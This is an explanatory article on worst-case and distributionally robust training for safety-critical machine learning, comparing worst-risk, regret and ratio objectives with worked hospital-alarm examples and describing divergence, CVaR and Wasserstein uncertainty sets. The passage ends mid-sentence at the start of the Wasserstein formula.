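# Worst-case training and testing when data are uncertain in safety-critical machine learning

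## What training on average loss leaves out

In worst-case training, developers choose a machine-learning model by its performance under the least favourable conditions they consider plausible. More commonly, they choose the model that makes the fewest errors on average over a collection of past examples. For many commercial uses, the average is the right measure. In diagnosis, robotic surgery or driving, however, one error can injure someone. The average can also mislead, because the examples may contain mistakes, conditions may change after training, and a hospital or a car meets a limited number of cases, which may not resemble the average. Worst-case methods draw on mid-twentieth-century statistical decision theory and on robust optimisation, the branch of mathematics concerned with decisions whose inputs are partly unknown.

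### Loss, risk and the training average

Supervised learning works from pairs (x, y). The input x might be a patient's vital signs, and the outcome y whether that patient's condition worsened within a day. A model h turns x into a prediction h(x), and a loss function L puts a number on the gap between prediction and outcome. For quantities a common choice is the squared difference (h(x) − y)²; for yes-or-no questions it is often 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk of a model is its expected loss over the probability distribution P from which cases come, with density f:

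R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)] = ∫∫ L(h(x), y) f(x, y) dy dx

With the 0-or-1 loss, risk is simply the probability of an error. Nobody knows P, so nobody can compute R(h). Developers do have a training set of n examples, and the average loss on that set is the empirical risk:

Rₙ(h) = (1/n) Σᵢ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the available model with the lowest Rₙ(h). Least squares and maximum likelihood are both examples.

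Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* sets out the conditions under which a low average loss on old examples predicts a low average loss on new ones. Inputs come independently from a fixed distribution P(x), outcomes follow a fixed conditional distribution P(y|x), and the training examples are independent observations of that same process. For any single model h, Rₙ(h) then converges to R(h) as n grows, by the law of large numbers. ERM needs a stronger guarantee because it searches many models and can choose one that did well by luck. The gap between Rₙ(h) and R(h) has to shrink for all the models at once. Vapnik calls this property uniform convergence and shows that it is both necessary and sufficient.

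How fast it shrinks depends on how flexible the class of models is. Vapnik measures flexibility by the VC dimension d, the largest number of points that the models can sort into two classes in every possible way. For yes-or-no predictions, with probability at least 1 − η, every model in the class satisfies

R(h) < Rₙ(h) + √[(d(ln(2n/d) + 1) − ln η) / n]

A linear rule over ten measurements has d = 11. With 10,000 examples and η at 5%, the square root is about 0.098, so a training error of 5% guarantees a true error below roughly 15%. A million examples reduce the margin to 1.2 percentage points. The bound is loose for good models because it must also cover error rates near one half, where chance variation is largest. When there are few examples relative to the flexibility of the class, Vapnik's remedy is structural risk minimisation, which minimises the training error and the margin together.

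All of this concerns the risk under the distribution that produced the training set. A million examples give a very precise estimate of that risk, but not of the risk if the model is later used on data from a different distribution.

### Safety as less risk and less uncertainty

Safety engineers have long aimed for more than a low average loss. In *Principles of engineering safety*, Möller and Hansson (2008) sorted 24 of their principles into four categories (inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards) and found that the distinction between risk and uncertainty helps to explain them. A decision is made under risk when the probabilities of its possible outcomes are known, and under uncertainty when they are unknown or known too imprecisely. Hansson's *Safe Design* (2006) gives roulette as an example of risk and the choice between two dinner parties as an example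 of uncertainty.

Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, applied the resulting definition to learned models: safety means reducing or minimising both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful events. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge that someone could obtain in principle, though perhaps not in practice. The randomness of a fair die is different because no amount of study removes it. ERM addresses risk, but nothing in its formula represents epistemic uncertainty.

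Hansson imagines a ship that is supposed to be unsinkable. In a probabilistic analysis, the chance of sinking is so low that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life saved. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit them anyway, because the analysis may be wrong and the result would then be a disaster. The same doubt applies to a model's excellent average on a test set.

Some decision theorists reply that probabilities can express every kind of uncertainty, so a careful enough average would already include the chance of being wrong. Varshney notes this position but keeps the distinction. In support of it, Hansson argues that it is hard to see how a calculation could accurately correct for its own possible error. This argument does not refute the probabilistic view, but it describes the position of a developer who cannot justify any particular probability that the data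 are unrepresentative.

The definition also counts an unwanted outcome as a harm only if its severity exceeds some threshold. Varshney therefore distinguishes uses such as medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing from uses such as choosing the compression of a video stream or the top story on a news page. Varshney considers ERM sufficient for the second group because errors have minor consequences and there is less uncertainty, since developers tend to have billions of examples and can run large experiments on live traffic. Varshney acknowledges that low stakes and plentiful data tend to go together but are not guaranteed to.

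The threshold is easier to apply to sudden harms than to slow ones. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) consider an advertising system that shows someone a lower-paying job, which may leave that person worse off years later. They don't call this a safety issue, because the harm is delayed and hypothetical. This keeps the definition workable but ignores small harms that add up over millions of people.

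The usual loss function depends only on the prediction and the outcome, but the harm done by the same mistake can also depend on the input x. A missed warning may be trivial for one patient and fatal for another. Worst-case training does not fix this, because it minimizes the worst case of whatever loss it is given, even if that loss measures the wrong thing.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

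Training data may be faulty or sparse. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of reward models, which learn from human judgements to score language models' answers. Different annotators apply different criteria, and the same annotator may be inconsistent over time, so some labels are unreliable. Where a region of inputs has no examples, predictions depend entirely on inductive bias, the assumptions that come with the chosen class of models. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe a fatal collision between a car on autopilot and a truck. The truck's height, its white colour against a bright sky and the positions of the vehicles were a very rare combination.

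A second source is a mismatch between training and use. The training data may be accurate and plentiful but come from a different setting. For example, a surgical robot may learn from well-trained surgeons performing elementary suturing gestures, then assist in real operations where the actions, surgeons and patients vary far more.

The last source is the finite number of cases on which a model is used. Risk is a long-run average, but a clinic may apply a diagnostic model to only a handful of patients. Varshney calls the average loss over the actual cases the operational risk, and points out that it can be far higher than the risk, even for the best possible model. Varshney adds that for a handful of patients, the maximum error matters more than the average.

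This last source, the finite set of cases, fits the definition of epistemic uncertainty less neatly than Varshney suggests. If the distribution of patients were known exactly, the chance of getting an unlucky few could be calculated, so it would count as risk. The uncertainty becomes epistemic when nobody can say which kinds of patient the few will be. This may be why it gets less attention. Hanselle and colleagues' list of ERM's weaknesses, published ten years after Varshney's, includes scarce data, wrong records and a changed distribution in use, but not the finite set of cases.

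### Kinds of shift

Mismatch has the most developed vocabulary of the three sources. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) describes the basic set-up, in which a model is trained on data from a source distribution but judged by its expected loss under a different target distribution. Any difference between the two distributions is a distribution shift. Vapnik's factorization of the joint distribution, P(x, y) = P(x)P(y|x), helps to distinguish the kinds of shift. An alarm that warns nurses when a patient is about to deteriorate can serve as an example.

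- **Covariate shift:** P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. The hospital begins to admit older patients, but a patient with given readings has the same prospects as before.
- **Label shift:** P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays the same. During an epidemic more patients deteriorate, with the same warning signs as ever.
- **Conditional shift:** P(y|x) changes. A new drug slows the heart, and a normal pulse is no longer reassuring. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses the name concept shift.

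The kinds of shift overlap. Suppose a reading is four times as common among patients who go on to deteriorate as among the rest. If 5% of all patients deteriorate, a patient with that reading has a 17% chance of doing so. If the epidemic raises the overall share to 10%, the chance rises to 31%. Label shift has therefore changed P(y|x) as well, but one unknown number, the overall share, determines the whole change. A general conditional shift has no such structure and is much harder to guard against.

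*Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) states that generalisation under shift is impossible without assumptions about the test distribution. If any reading could come to mean its opposite, past data would be no guide. So developers who want protection have to say which changes they regard as possible.

### Minimising the maximum

Varshney gathers whatever is unknown into one symbol, θ. It can stand for the distribution in use, for the share of wrong labels, or for the part of the input space from which the few actual cases will come. R(h, θ) is then the expected loss of model h if θ holds. With Θ for the collection of all values of θ that the developers consider plausible, the general worst-case objective is

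minimise over h the maximum over θ in Θ of R(h, θ)

The inner step finds the worst θ for a given model. The outer step selects the model whose risk under its worst θ is lowest. Varshney's formulas are a variant that compares R(h, θ) with the lowest risk attainable under the same θ, as a difference or a ratio.

The rule goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald. Decision theorists call it minimax when it concerns losses and maximin when it concerns gains. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) thought it generally reasonable when prior probabilities over the possible distributions do not exist or the experimenter does not know them.

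When θ ranges over probability distributions, Θ is an uncertainty set and the method is distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* warns that too broad a set gives an overcautious model that may fit the data poorly, while too narrow a set misses changes that matter.

### A hospital alarm with two candidate models

An invented example shows how far the two rules can diverge. A hospital trains its alarm on 10,000 patient records, 9,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B. The groups might be two age bands or two wards. Training produces two candidate models. Every error counts the same, and each model's error rate within each group stays the same in use.

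| | Errors in group A | Errors in group B | Average over the records | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 4% | 20% | 5.6% | 20% |
| Model 2 | 7% | 10% | 7.3% | 10% |

ERM selects Model 1, which makes 560 errors on the records (360 in A and 200 in B), over Model 2, which makes 730 (630 in A and 100 in B). The worst-group rule selects Model 2 because its error rate in B, the worse group for both models, is 10%, compared with 20% for Model 1. Choosing Model 2 over Model 1 means 100 fewer errors in B but 270 more in A.

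The worst-group rule is the min–max objective when θ is the share of group B among the patients the alarm will be used on, which can be anything from none to all. At a share q, Model 1 errs on (4 + 16q)% of patients and Model 2 on (7 + 3q)%. Both error rates rise with q, so each model does worst at q = 1, where every patient belongs to B. The two rates are equal at q = 3/13, or about 23%. Model 1 is better on average at the 10% share in the training records, but in a ward where half the patients belong to B, it errs on 12% of all patients there, compared with 8.5% for Model 2.

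A hospital that could assign well-founded probabilities to q would not need to consider the worst case. It would calculate the expected share of B and choose Model 2 if that exceeded 23%. Without such probabilities, it has to decide which shares to allow for, and that decision can change which model it chooses. If the hospital can rule out any share above 20%, the highest error rate is 7.2% for Model 1 and 7.6% for Model 2, so the min–max rule also picks Model 1.

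## Choosing what the worst case is measured against

In the hospital example, the worst-group rule compared the two models by their raw error rates. But some patients are harder to predict than others, and no model may be able to avoid most of the errors that Model 2 makes in group B. Developers have to decide whether to count unavoidable errors when they compare models, which can change the model they choose.

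Let R\*(θ) stand for the lowest risk that any allowed model could reach if developers knew θ. They can then look for the model h that minimises one of three quantities:

- the worst risk, max over θ of R(h, θ)
- the worst regret, max over θ of R(h, θ) − R\*(θ)
- the worst ratio, max over θ of R(h, θ) / R\*(θ)

Regret is the part of the risk that a better choice of model would have avoided. Some papers call it excess risk.

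### Safety margins, safety factors and the hospital alarm

Varshney and Alemzadeh connect regret and the ratio with the reserves that engineers build into structures. The ratio corresponds to the safety factor, which is the largest load a structure can bear divided by its design load. Regret corresponds to the safety margin, which is the difference between those two loads. The correspondence is loose, because engineers want a large reserve, while developers want a model's risk to be close to R\*(θ).

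Suppose the best possible model for group A alone would be wrong for 3% of that group's patients, and the best for group B alone would be wrong for 9%. The two candidates then compare as follows.

| | Regret in A | Regret in B | Ratio in A | Ratio in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 point | 11 points | 1.33 | 2.22 |
| Model 2 | 4 points | 1 point | 2.33 | 1.11 |

Model 2 has the lower worst risk (10% against 20%) and the lower worst regret (4 points against 11), but Model 1 has a slightly lower worst ratio (2.22 against 2.33). Including mixed wards does not change these results. No single model can beat the best specialist in either group, so a model's regret or ratio in a mixed ward never exceeds the higher of its values in the two separate groups.

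Dividing a model's error rate by the lowest attainable rate gives great weight to groups where errors are already rare. For example, a model might err on 0.05% of low-risk patients, where 0.01% is attainable, and on 30% of high-risk patients, where 10% is attainable. The ratio is 5 for the low-risk patients and 3 for the high-risk patients, so the low-risk group is the worst case, even though the model makes only 4 avoidable errors per 10,000 patients in that group, compared with 2,000 per 10,000 in the high-risk group.

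Varshney and Alemzadeh also describe a ratio that compares groups with each other. For fairness, they suggest limiting the risk of harm in a protected group to 5/4 of the risk for everyone else. If B is the protected group, Model 1's ratio is 5 and Model 2's is 1.43. A pair of specialists, one for each group, would have a ratio of 3. By this measure the specialists are worse than Model 2, even though they make fewer errors in both groups.

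### Why noisy distributions capture DRO

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives a small example in which DRO chooses badly. The task is to estimate a distribution's mean under squared error loss. Under P₁, every observation is 0.1. Under P₂, observations are 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the mean is 0.5. The only candidate estimates are 0.3 and 0.6.

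| Estimate | Risk under P₁ | Risk under P₂ | Regret under P₁ | Regret under P₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |

DRO chooses 0.6 because its worst risk is 0.26, while the other estimate's is 0.29. However, the worst regret of 0.6 is 0.21, compared with 0.03 for the other estimate. Under P₂, every estimate has a risk of at least 0.25 because the observations vary. This fixed amount makes P₂ the worst distribution for both candidates, so P₁ doesn't affect DRO's choice, even though the choice matters far more there. Subtracting R\*(θ) from the risk removes the fixed amount.

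Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, worked out when this happens in linear regression with several groups. Each group k has its own best slope βₖ and an error variance σₖ² that no linear model can remove. With a single input of variance 1, a model with slope b has risk (b − βₖ)² + σₖ² in group k and regret (b − βₖ)². Group DRO, which minimises the highest risk in any group, can end up fitting only the noisiest group. For example, if a noiseless group has a best slope of 1 and a noisy group has a best slope of 3 and σ² = 4, group DRO gives a slope of 3, the best slope for the noisy group. Minimising the worst regret gives 2, halfway between the two groups' best slopes.

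Mo and colleagues also discuss an older measure, the gain over a common baseline such as predicting the average for everyone. It does not use R\*(θ). But if the inputs don't help predict the outcome in one group, no model can beat the baseline there, and the rule returns the baseline for all groups.

Regret can mislead too. Agarwal and Zhang give a counterexample with three models, in which ε is a tiny positive number.

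| | Risk under P₁ | Risk under P₂ | Worst risk | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| f₂ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| f₃ | 0.5 + ε | 0.4 | 0.5 + ε | 0.5 + ε |

The regret rule chooses f₂, whose risk is ε lower than f₃'s under P₁ but 0.5 higher under P₂. DRO chooses f₃, which Agarwal and Zhang consider arguably right. The rules disagree because f₁ has zero risk under P₁, which sets R\* to zero there. Without f₁, the worst regret would be 0.5 for f₂ and only ε for f₃, and the regret rule would also choose f₃. So a model that neither rule would select can change which of the others the regret rule selects. In practice, f₁ might be a model that has overfitted to a single hospital. Worst risk does not have this weakness, because a model's worst risk does not depend on the other candidates.

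### The guarantee and the cost of computing it

Agarwal and Zhang call their method minimax regret optimisation (MRO). With high probability, a model that MRO trains on n examples has, under every distribution in the uncertainty set, a regret of at most

min over h of max over θ of [R(h, θ) − R\*(θ)] + a term of order M/√n

The last term also grows with the complexity of the class of models and, slowly, with the number of distributions. The guarantee covers only distributions that developers can produce by reweighting the training data, so M is the largest weight any training example can receive. To represent a ward with nobody from group A, the hospital would give each B record a weight of 10 and each A record a weight of 0. No weights can represent a kind of patient who is missing from the records. The proof also assumes a finite number of distributions and a loss that stays between 0 and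 1 and changes continuously with the prediction.

The bound's leading term remains even with unlimited data, because MRO cannot find a model with low regret everywhere if none exists. If the loss is squared error and the average of any two allowed models is also allowed, the last term shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n. Agarwal and Zhang show that under the same conditions, DRO's worst-case risk can still approach its optimum no faster than about 1/√n, because raw losses fluctuate more than differences between losses.

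Their algorithm treats training as a game between a player who picks models and an opponent who picks distributions:

1. For each distribution, train a model for that distribution alone and use its average loss as the estimate of R\*(θ).
2. Give every distribution the same weight and train one model on the weighted mixture.
3. Calculate this model's regret under each distribution, and increase the weights of the distributions where it is high.
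4. Train a new model on the new mixture and return to step 3.

The output is all the models from steps 2 to 4, and the user draws one at random. Agarwal and Zhang suggest n² rounds, where n is the number of records, so that stopping early adds less error than having limited data does. For the hospital's 10,000 records, that would mean 100 million complete training runs.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, replaced the complete runs with small updates, each based on one random example from each of m groups. Their method trains a specialist for each group with T updates, then measures the specialists' risks on T further examples per group. A final T updates adjust the shared model and the group weights together. The worst regret ends up within roughly √(log m / T) of the lowest possible. Minimising worst risk to the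 same accuracy needs only the final stage, so minimising worst regret takes about three times as many examples.

Zhang and colleagues also designed a version that runs the stages side by side and can return a model at any time. Early on, its specialists are poor, so it overestimates R\*(θ) and underestimates regret. Zhang and colleagues proved that this bias fades quickly enough to leave the rate of convergence almost unchanged. Both versions assume that each group's risk is convex in the model's parameters, which is not true of neural networks.

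### When regret changes the answer

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (Fiechtner and Blanchet, 2025) compares the objectives on a textbook problem. A newsvendor buys newspapers at 0.1, sells them at 2 and must order before knowing demand. Past demand averages 100 with a standard deviation of 10. The uncertainty set contains every demand distribution within a Wasserstein distance of 10 of the past one. This distance measures how far the demand figures must move to turn one distribution into another.

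| Rule | Papers ordered | Lowest expected profit | Highest expected profit | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 116.60 | 167.36 | 206.07 | 6.04 |
| DRO | 111.54 | 167.57 | 204.53 | 8.79 |
| Minimax regret | 125.48 | 166.55 | 206.39 | 3.07 |

DRO improves the lowest expected profit by 0.21 over ERM, but its worst regret is 2.75 higher. The regret rule orders more papers than ERM because an unsold paper costs 0.1 and a missed sale costs 1.9. If papers were expensive to buy, the regret rule could order fewer than ERM. DRO becomes more cautious as the uncertainty set grows, regardless of prices.

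Often, though, minimising worst-case regret leads to nearly the same solution as ordinary training. Fiechtner and Blanchet proved that when the loss is smooth and ERM has a single solution, a small uncertainty set shifts DRO's solution away from ERM's in proportion to the set's radius, while the regret solution hardly moves. If the loss is jointly quadratic in the decision and the uncertain quantity, with a single best decision, ERM minimises the worst-case regret at every radius.

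Where regret matters, it can be hard to compute. For piecewise linear losses, finding the worst regret of even a single given decision is NP-hard, so no efficient general algorithm exists unless P = NP. The worst risk is still easy to compute for these losses. Fiechtner and Blanchet offer a tractable approximation of the worst regret. Their regret is ex-ante, meaning that it compares a decision with the best one for the whole distribution. Ex-post regret instead compares it with the best decision for each case in hindsight. Ex-post regret is easier to handle but of little use for prediction, because the best prediction in hindsight is the right answer, which has zero loss. Ex-post regret therefore equals risk, including the part due to noise.

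Nietert and Kuhn (2026), in *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, found a bigger advantage for regret. This is consistent with the result about quadratic losses, because a regression loss such as (bx − y)² multiplies the slope b by the uncertain input x before squaring, so it is not quadratic in b and x together. When a regression predicts m outcomes from at least m inputs, DRO's worst regret can exceed the best achievable by a factor of about √m, and ERM's has no upper limit. With a single outcome, DRO's worst regret is within a constant factor of the best achievable. The gap arises when unpredictable variation is spread over many outcomes, as in the noise problem above.

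Nietert and Kuhn obtained the same best rate with a simpler method that never calculates R\*(θ). The method is ordinary least squares with a penalty on the size of the coefficients. In their simulations, the ranking of methods depended on the radius they gave each one. The penalized method did best when the radius was smaller than the true shift, and MRO did best at most larger radii. At very large radii, plain ERM beat all the robust methods.

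### Unknown class proportions

An older line of work deals with label shift. Since only the class proportions are unknown, developers may be able to avoid worst-case reasoning by postponing their choice. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, describe a way to do this for two classes. They characterise each classifier by its true positive rate TP, the share of positive cases that it detects, and its false positive rate FP, the share of negative cases that it wrongly flags. Neither rate depends on the class proportions. If p is the share of positive cases, the expected cost is

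p (1 − TP) × (cost of a miss) + (1 − p) FP × (cost of a false alarm)

On a graph of TP against FP, classifiers with the same expected cost lie on a straight line whose slope depends only on p and the two costs. Whatever the slope, the classifier with the lowest expected cost lies on the upper-left edge of the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. Developers can therefore discard every classifier that is not on this edge and choose among the rest once they know p and the costs. Suppose negative cases outnumber positive ones by five to one. If both errors cost the same, the slope is 5, and a classifier with few false alarms is best. If a miss costs 25 times as much as a false alarm, the slope is 1/5, and a more sensitive classifier is best.

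This works if someone eventually learns the proportions and can switch classifiers. Otherwise, a single classifier has to handle all the possible proportions. In *Minimax Regret Classifier for Imprecise Class Distributions*, Alaiz-Rodríguez, Guerrero-Curieses and Cid-Sueiro (2007) trained neural networks to do this while minimizing the worst regret. When the proportions can be anything, a classifier's regret is highest at an extreme where every case belongs to the same class. The best classifier there always predicts that class, so R\* is the loss from a correct decision and doesn't need to be estimated. If correct decisions have the same loss in every class, as with the 0-or-1 loss, minimizing the worst regret and minimizing the worst risk give the same classifier.

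Minimizing the worst risk and minimizing the worst regret produce different classifiers when some correct decisions are worth more than others. In one of the datasets that Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues used, an insurance company gains 17 units by contacting a customer who will buy and loses 1 by contacting one who will not. Contacting nobody costs nothing. Risk is highest when there are no buyers. The classifier trained to minimize the worst risk kept it to 0.02, but its worst regret was 16.32 because it gave up nearly all the possible gain. The classifier trained to minimize the worst regret had a worst risk of 0.86 and a worst regret of 0.92, compared with a worst regret of 2.78 for ordinary training.

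Partial knowledge of the proportions helps a great deal. For the same company, Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues assumed that between 3% and 85% of customers were buyers. Within that range, the classifier trained for all proportions had a worst regret of 0.77, while one trained for the range had 0.17. On Australian credit records, within the range they assumed there, training for all proportions gave a worst regret of 0.64, compared with 0.03 for ordinary training. *Discrete Box-Constrained Minimax Classifier for Uncertain and Imbalanced Class Proportions* applies similar bounds to the worst-risk objective. When the objective is regret, the bounds mean that the extreme situations are no longer pure classes, so developers have to estimate R\*.

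### Which objective suits which duty

The right objective depends on what developers owe the people affected. Minimizing the worst risk suits a duty to keep harm below a fixed level for everyone. If the alarm misses a patient's deterioration, the patient is no better off because the deterioration was hard to predict. If nurses can watch a ward without the alarm, a model that makes too many errors should not run there, even if its error rate is close to the lowest attainable.

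Regret is a suitable measure when a system must do as well as circumstances allow, as in a service that cannot turn anyone away. There, DRO might focus on patients for whom no model can predict well, and so do worse for patients it could help. In reinforcement learning, where systems learn from rewards, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that a policy is close to the best attainable under every possible shift if and only if it comes close to minimising the worst expected regret. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* uses regret to evaluate methods that minimise something else, such as DRO and robust satisficing, which limits how fast losses may rise above an acceptable level as the data shift.

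The ratio is harder to defend where errors injure people, because it can give a few injuries in a low-risk group priority over many in a high-risk one. It suits a promise about relative error, such as that no group will face more than twice the error rate of the best available model, though neither hospital model would meet that limit.

Developers can also combine objectives by turning one into a limit. A hospital might reject any model that errs on more than 15% of either group, then choose the remaining model with the lowest worst-case regret. Without the limit, it could choose a model with a 40% error rate on one group, because the regret there would be only one percentage point if the best attainable rate were 39%.

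### Estimating the best attainable risk

Except in special cases such as completely unknown class proportions, developers have to estimate R\*(θ), usually by training a specialist model for each group and measuring its risk. Suppose the hospital measured the 3% for group A on 9,000 fresh records. The standard error would be about 0.18 percentage points. If the true figure were just above 3.15%, which is within one standard error, Model 2 would have the lower worst ratio instead of Model 1, so that comparison is too close to rely on. The regret comparison holds whatever the true values of R\*(θ) are. Model 2 achieves 10% in group B, so Model 1's regret there is at least 10 points. Model 2's regret cannot exceed 7 points in A, and in B it is always 10 points lower than Model 1's.

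The estimate can be too low or too high. A specialist's error on its own training records is usually too low, especially in a small group whose records a flexible model can memorise. If the estimates fall to zero in every group, regret equals raw risk. A poorly trained specialist's high error makes the group look inherently difficult, so the objective understates the shared model's regret there.

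This is most likely to happen to groups with few or poor records, who may already be badly served. Suppose that another thousand records or a better sensor would lower the specialist's error in group B from 9% to 5%. Model 2's regret in B would then be 5 points instead of 1, and B would replace A as the group where it falls furthest short. The hospital can partly check for this problem by training the specialist on increasing numbers of B records. If the error is still falling when all the records are in use, 9% is not the lowest attainable.

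## Describing the shifts to guard against

Developers can't list every distribution they consider plausible, so they define the uncertainty set (many papers call it an ambiguity set) with a rule, such as "every distribution within a certain distance of the training data" or "every mixture of these groups". *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) surveys the main rules and derives the worst-case loss under each.

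Suppose a model's losses on ten training records are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, with an average of 0.2. If the set of distributions to guard against includes every distribution over these records, the worst one contains only the last record, and the expected loss is 0.8. Few developers would plan for a hospital whose patients are all identical, so they need a rule that excludes this distribution but keeps realistic ones.

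### Divergence balls

Let P̂ be the distribution that gives each of the n training records a weight of 1/n. Another distribution Q gives record i the weight qᵢ, so the record becomes tᵢ = n qᵢ times as common. An f-divergence summarises these ratios in one number:

D(Q, P̂) = (1/n) Σᵢ φ(tᵢ)

Here φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0, so the divergence is zero when no weight changes. A divergence ball of radius r contains every Q whose divergence is at most r. The chi-squared divergence has φ(t) = (t − 1)²/2, and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence has φ(t) = t log t − t + 1. Kuhn and colleagues omit the factor of 1/2 from the chi-squared divergence, so a radius of 0.125 here corresponds to 0.25 in their survey.

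Finding the worst Q directly means solving for n weights. The dual problem has only two unknowns, a and λ:

worst expected loss = minimum over a and λ ≥ 0 of a + λr + (1/n) Σᵢ λ φ\*((ℓᵢ − a)/λ)

In this formula, ℓᵢ is the loss on record i, and φ\*(s) is the largest value of st − φ(t) over all t. Kuhn and colleagues prove that the two sides are equal whenever r is positive and φ is continuous at 1.

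For the chi-squared divergence, φ\*(s) = s + s²/2 as long as no weight falls to zero. The best a is then the average loss, and the best λ is √(V/2r), where V is the variance of the losses. Substituting both gives

worst expected loss = average loss + √(2rV)

The ten losses have a variance of 0.064. With a radius of 0.125, the worst expected loss is 0.2 + √0.016, or about 0.33. Each record's weight increases linearly with its loss, so the weight of the record with a loss of 0.8 rises from 10% to 21.9%, and the weight of each record with zero loss falls to 6.0%.

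Under the KL divergence, the worst weights are proportional to exp(ℓᵢ/λ), which concentrates the extra weight on the highest losses. The worst expected loss is the minimum over λ of λr + λ log[(1/n) Σᵢ exp(ℓᵢ/λ)]. At the same radius of 0.125, this loss is 0.34, close to the chi-squared result because the two functions φ are nearly equal around t = 1.

### A cap on the weights

Developers can also limit how much more common any record may become. If no weight may exceed 1/β times its original value, the worst distribution puts the maximum weight on the highest losses and none on the rest. The worst expected loss is then the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction β of cases. With β = 0.2, the cap is 5, so the two worst records get 50% each and the CVaR is (0.5 + 0.8)/2 = 0.65.

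This is a divergence ball too. Its φ is zero for ratios between 0 and 1/β and infinite above that, and the dual reduces to

CVaR = minimum over a of a + (1/β) × the average of max(ℓᵢ − a, 0)

When a is 0.5, only the last record exceeds the threshold, by 0.3. The average excess is 0.03, which gives 0.5 + 0.03/0.2 = 0.65.

The table shows the weight of a single record under each rule.

| Loss | Records | Training data | Chi-squared, r = 0.125 | KL, r = 0.125 | CVaR, worst fifth |
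|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10% | 6.0% | 6.4% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 10% | 8.0% | 7.6% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 10% | 10.0% | 9.0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 10% | 12.0% | 10.6% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 10% | 15.9% | 14.9% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 10% | 21.9% | 24.8% | 50% |
| **Expected loss** | | **0.20** | **0.33** | **0.34** | **0.65** |

The cap protects every subgroup that makes up at least a fraction β of the training distribution, whether or not anyone has identified it. In the hospital example, a ward with only B patients needs weights of 10, so a CVaR over the worst fifth doesn't cover it, but one over the worst tenth does.

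### What reweighting leaves out

A chi-squared, KL or CVaR set built on the training records can only change how much weight each record gets, so the worst expected loss in the example never exceeds 0.8, however large the radius. If a hospital replaces its thermometers and every reading rises by a tenth of a degree, the new readings may match none of the old records. The KL and chi-squared divergences are then infinite, even though the change is tiny.

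Some other divergences do allow new cases. The total variation distance, with φ(t) = |t − 1|/2, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. With a radius of 0.1, the worst distribution moves 10% of the probability from the lowest losses to the highest. If the probability can move only to existing records, the expected loss rises from 0.2 to 0.28. If it can move to any possible case, and the model would have a loss of 5 on some input that no record contains, the expected loss rises to 0.7. Kuhn and colleagues note that most papers on total variation use the version restricted to existing records.

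The direction of the KL divergence also matters, because it is not symmetric. A ball based on the divergence of Q from P̂ allows observed records to have zero weight but excludes new cases. Reversing the two distributions gives a ball that allows new cases but requires every observed record to keep some weight.

### The link to variance penalties

The chi-squared formula adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average loss, so protecting against reweighting penalizes uneven losses. *Robust Sampling in Deep Learning* (Cobo Aguilera, Artés-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2020) describes how Namkoong and Duchi used this link to train models on small datasets. They set the radius to ρ/n, where ρ reflects the desired confidence. The worst expected loss is then the average loss plus √(2ρV/n), apart from a small error term. The penalty shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as the sampling error of an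 average does, so it discourages models whose low average loss may be largely due to luck.

Penalising the variance directly is riskier, because a model can reduce the variance by doing worse on easy cases. With a radius of 2, the formula gives the ten losses a score of 0.71. If the four zeros rise to 0.1, the average rises from 0.20 to 0.24, but the score falls to 0.69. A developer minimising this score would prefer the second model, although it is worse on four records and better on none. The true worst case never uses negative weights, so raising a loss can't lower it. In this example the formula matches the true worst case only up to a radius of 0.8, where the weights of the zero-loss records reach zero. If the loss is convex in the model's parameters, the robust objective is also convex, but the variance-penalised objective generally isn't.

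Cobo Aguilera and colleagues tested an approximation to distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) that takes little compute on image classifiers. They replaced part of each batch or each pass through the data with copies of the images that had produced the highest losses. With dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, the gains were small and not statistically significant, and no setting helped consistently. Without dropout, the gains were significant and about as large as those from dropout itself. This fits the view of robust training as a form of regularisation, meaning any technique that discourages overfitting. The results are weaker evidence about DRO itself, because repeating difficult images solves the worst-case problem only approximately.

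### Wasserstein balls

A Wasserstein ball lets the records themselves move. The 1-Wasserstein distance between Q and P̂ is the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. If z stands for a case and ‖z − zᵢ‖ for its distance from record i, the worst expected loss over a ball of radius r is

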